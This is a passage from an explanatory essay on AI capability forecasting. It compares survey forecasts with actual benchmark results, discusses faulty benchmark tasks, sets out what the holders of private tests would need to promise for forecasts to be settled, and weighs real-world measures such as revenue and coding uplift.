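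The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts much later dates, but for a more demanding target than an Automated Coder. AI could take over a company's programming long before it met a broader standard, so the two sets of dates don't necessarily conflict. Even forecasters who share a target can differ by decades while expecting similar scores next year. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that such AI is several decades away. A forecaster can agree with Erdil without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, if they consider the scores a poor guide to real work. A better private test of the same skills would do little to settle that disagreement.

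### How benchmark forecasts have fared

Forecasters have done fairly well at predicting scores a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its readers and followers, to predict the best results at the end of the year. Respondents tended to expect fast progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

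| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 results helped the forecasters somewhat by raising three of the starting scores early in the survey. The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. Some had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skill, so they were predicting the companies' behaviour as well as the models' ability.

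On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. OpenAI's audit then found so many faulty tasks that a model solving only the sound ones could score at most about 84 per cent. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models' ability correctly but expected higher scores than the faulty tasks allowed.

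FrontierMath had the opposite problem. The forecast was almost exactly right, but Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems. If models could not have passed any of those, a score of 40.7 per cent would mean the best model was solving about 70 per cent of the sound problems. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly and still misjudge how good AI is at mathematics.

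A more formal forecast, from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues' *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), was off by about the same amount on SWE-bench Verified. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' Chatbot Arena ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve relating ratings to benchmark scores. When they tested the method on past results for 38 models, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates.

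For January 2026, they predicted 87 per cent with the best available harness and 54 per cent with a simple one. The actual best score was 80.9 per cent, about 6 points below the higher forecast and well within the method's usual error. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored the growing use of extra computing while models answer. Their curve also assumed that a perfect model could score 100 per cent, which the faulty tasks made unlikely. The 54 per cent forecast applied to their own harness, so scores from a public leaderboard can't show whether it was right.

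Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Progress was unusually fast in this period, so the comparison favours people who always expect fast progress.

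None of these results tests a forecast several years ahead. Ho and colleagues extended their linked scale of benchmark results by three years, to October 2028, and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months at a doubling time of four months. They call the forecast naive because it takes no account of what drives the trend. Confusing a 40-hour working week with a 168-hour calendar week would also move a date by about eight months.

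### Settling forecasts on a private test

Forecasters can learn from a prediction only if someone can later determine whether it was right. One question in the AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks. It came from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested some models that might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3 per cent, then revised it to 72.6 per cent.

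Private tests are more exposed to such problems because only the holder can produce the missing score. The answer to whether any model would score above 60 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of September 2026 depends on the version of the test, since the record was below 60 per cent on the original problems and far above it on the corrected ones. Whether a model would pass 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the same date depends on the harness. ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5, so a question about the best verified score would have excluded one of the strongest candidates.

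Cancelled questions can also bias the record. Testers often retire a benchmark because models are close to mastering it. Suppose a model would have passed 90 per cent on six of ten benchmarks by the deadline. If testers retire four of those six early and forecasters cancel the questions about them, the model passes 90 per cent on only two of the remaining six. The success rate among settled questions is then 33 per cent instead of 60, which makes forecasters who expected slow progress look more accurate than they are.

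To prevent this, the holder of a private test would have to make several promises before anyone forecasts:

- Keep the original questions and scoring rules, and report scores on both versions after a correction.
- Name the harness, the spending limit, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating.
- Test every model that meets a stated rule, such as any new release from the five largest developers, within a fixed time, and announce any model it could not test.
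- Say what will happen if the test ends early, and give another organisation enough material to finish the job.
- Publish each score to everyone at once, and bar its staff and the developers it tests from forecasting with advance knowledge.

The rule on cheating alone would decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a 24-hour horizon.

Running old versions for years costs money, and a company can withdraw a model or change its terms, so no tester can guarantee that every score will be available. The questions most likely to remain answerable have a deadline within a year and a stated fallback, but the forecasts that matter most for planning cover much longer periods.

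### Whether real-world measures should count for more

One response is to forecast what AI does outside tests, and the AI Digest survey gives some support for this. Its forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but predicting scores well evidently didn't help them much in predicting AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Epoch AI adds that RE-Bench tasks give clear and rapid feedback, unlike research in a code base of millions of lines, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do AI research on its own.

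The blog Second Thoughts made a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's estimate that progress was running at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. That figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while coding uplift was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. It also now thinks that uplift started lower than the scenario assumed, and says this is part of the reason uplift looks so far behind.

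Real-world measures can also overstate progress. Engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up, so a trend in self-reported uplift may reflect growing enthusiasm as well as real gains in speed. Revenue can rise because a company raises prices or finds new customers, and it reveals little about unreleased models, such as those that made Anthropic's acceleration visible. A tester can give the same private tasks to an old model and a new one, but no one can repeat last year's sales under this year's conditions.

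Uplift is the better guide to the threshold because it is close to what the forecaster wants to know, so the AI Futures Project gives it the most weight. The project concedes that time horizons are easier to measure, which makes them more useful for estimating the rate of progress. A controlled study that timed engineers with and without AI could help estimate both the threshold and the rate, but METR's experience suggests that such studies will get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer engineers will agree to work without it.
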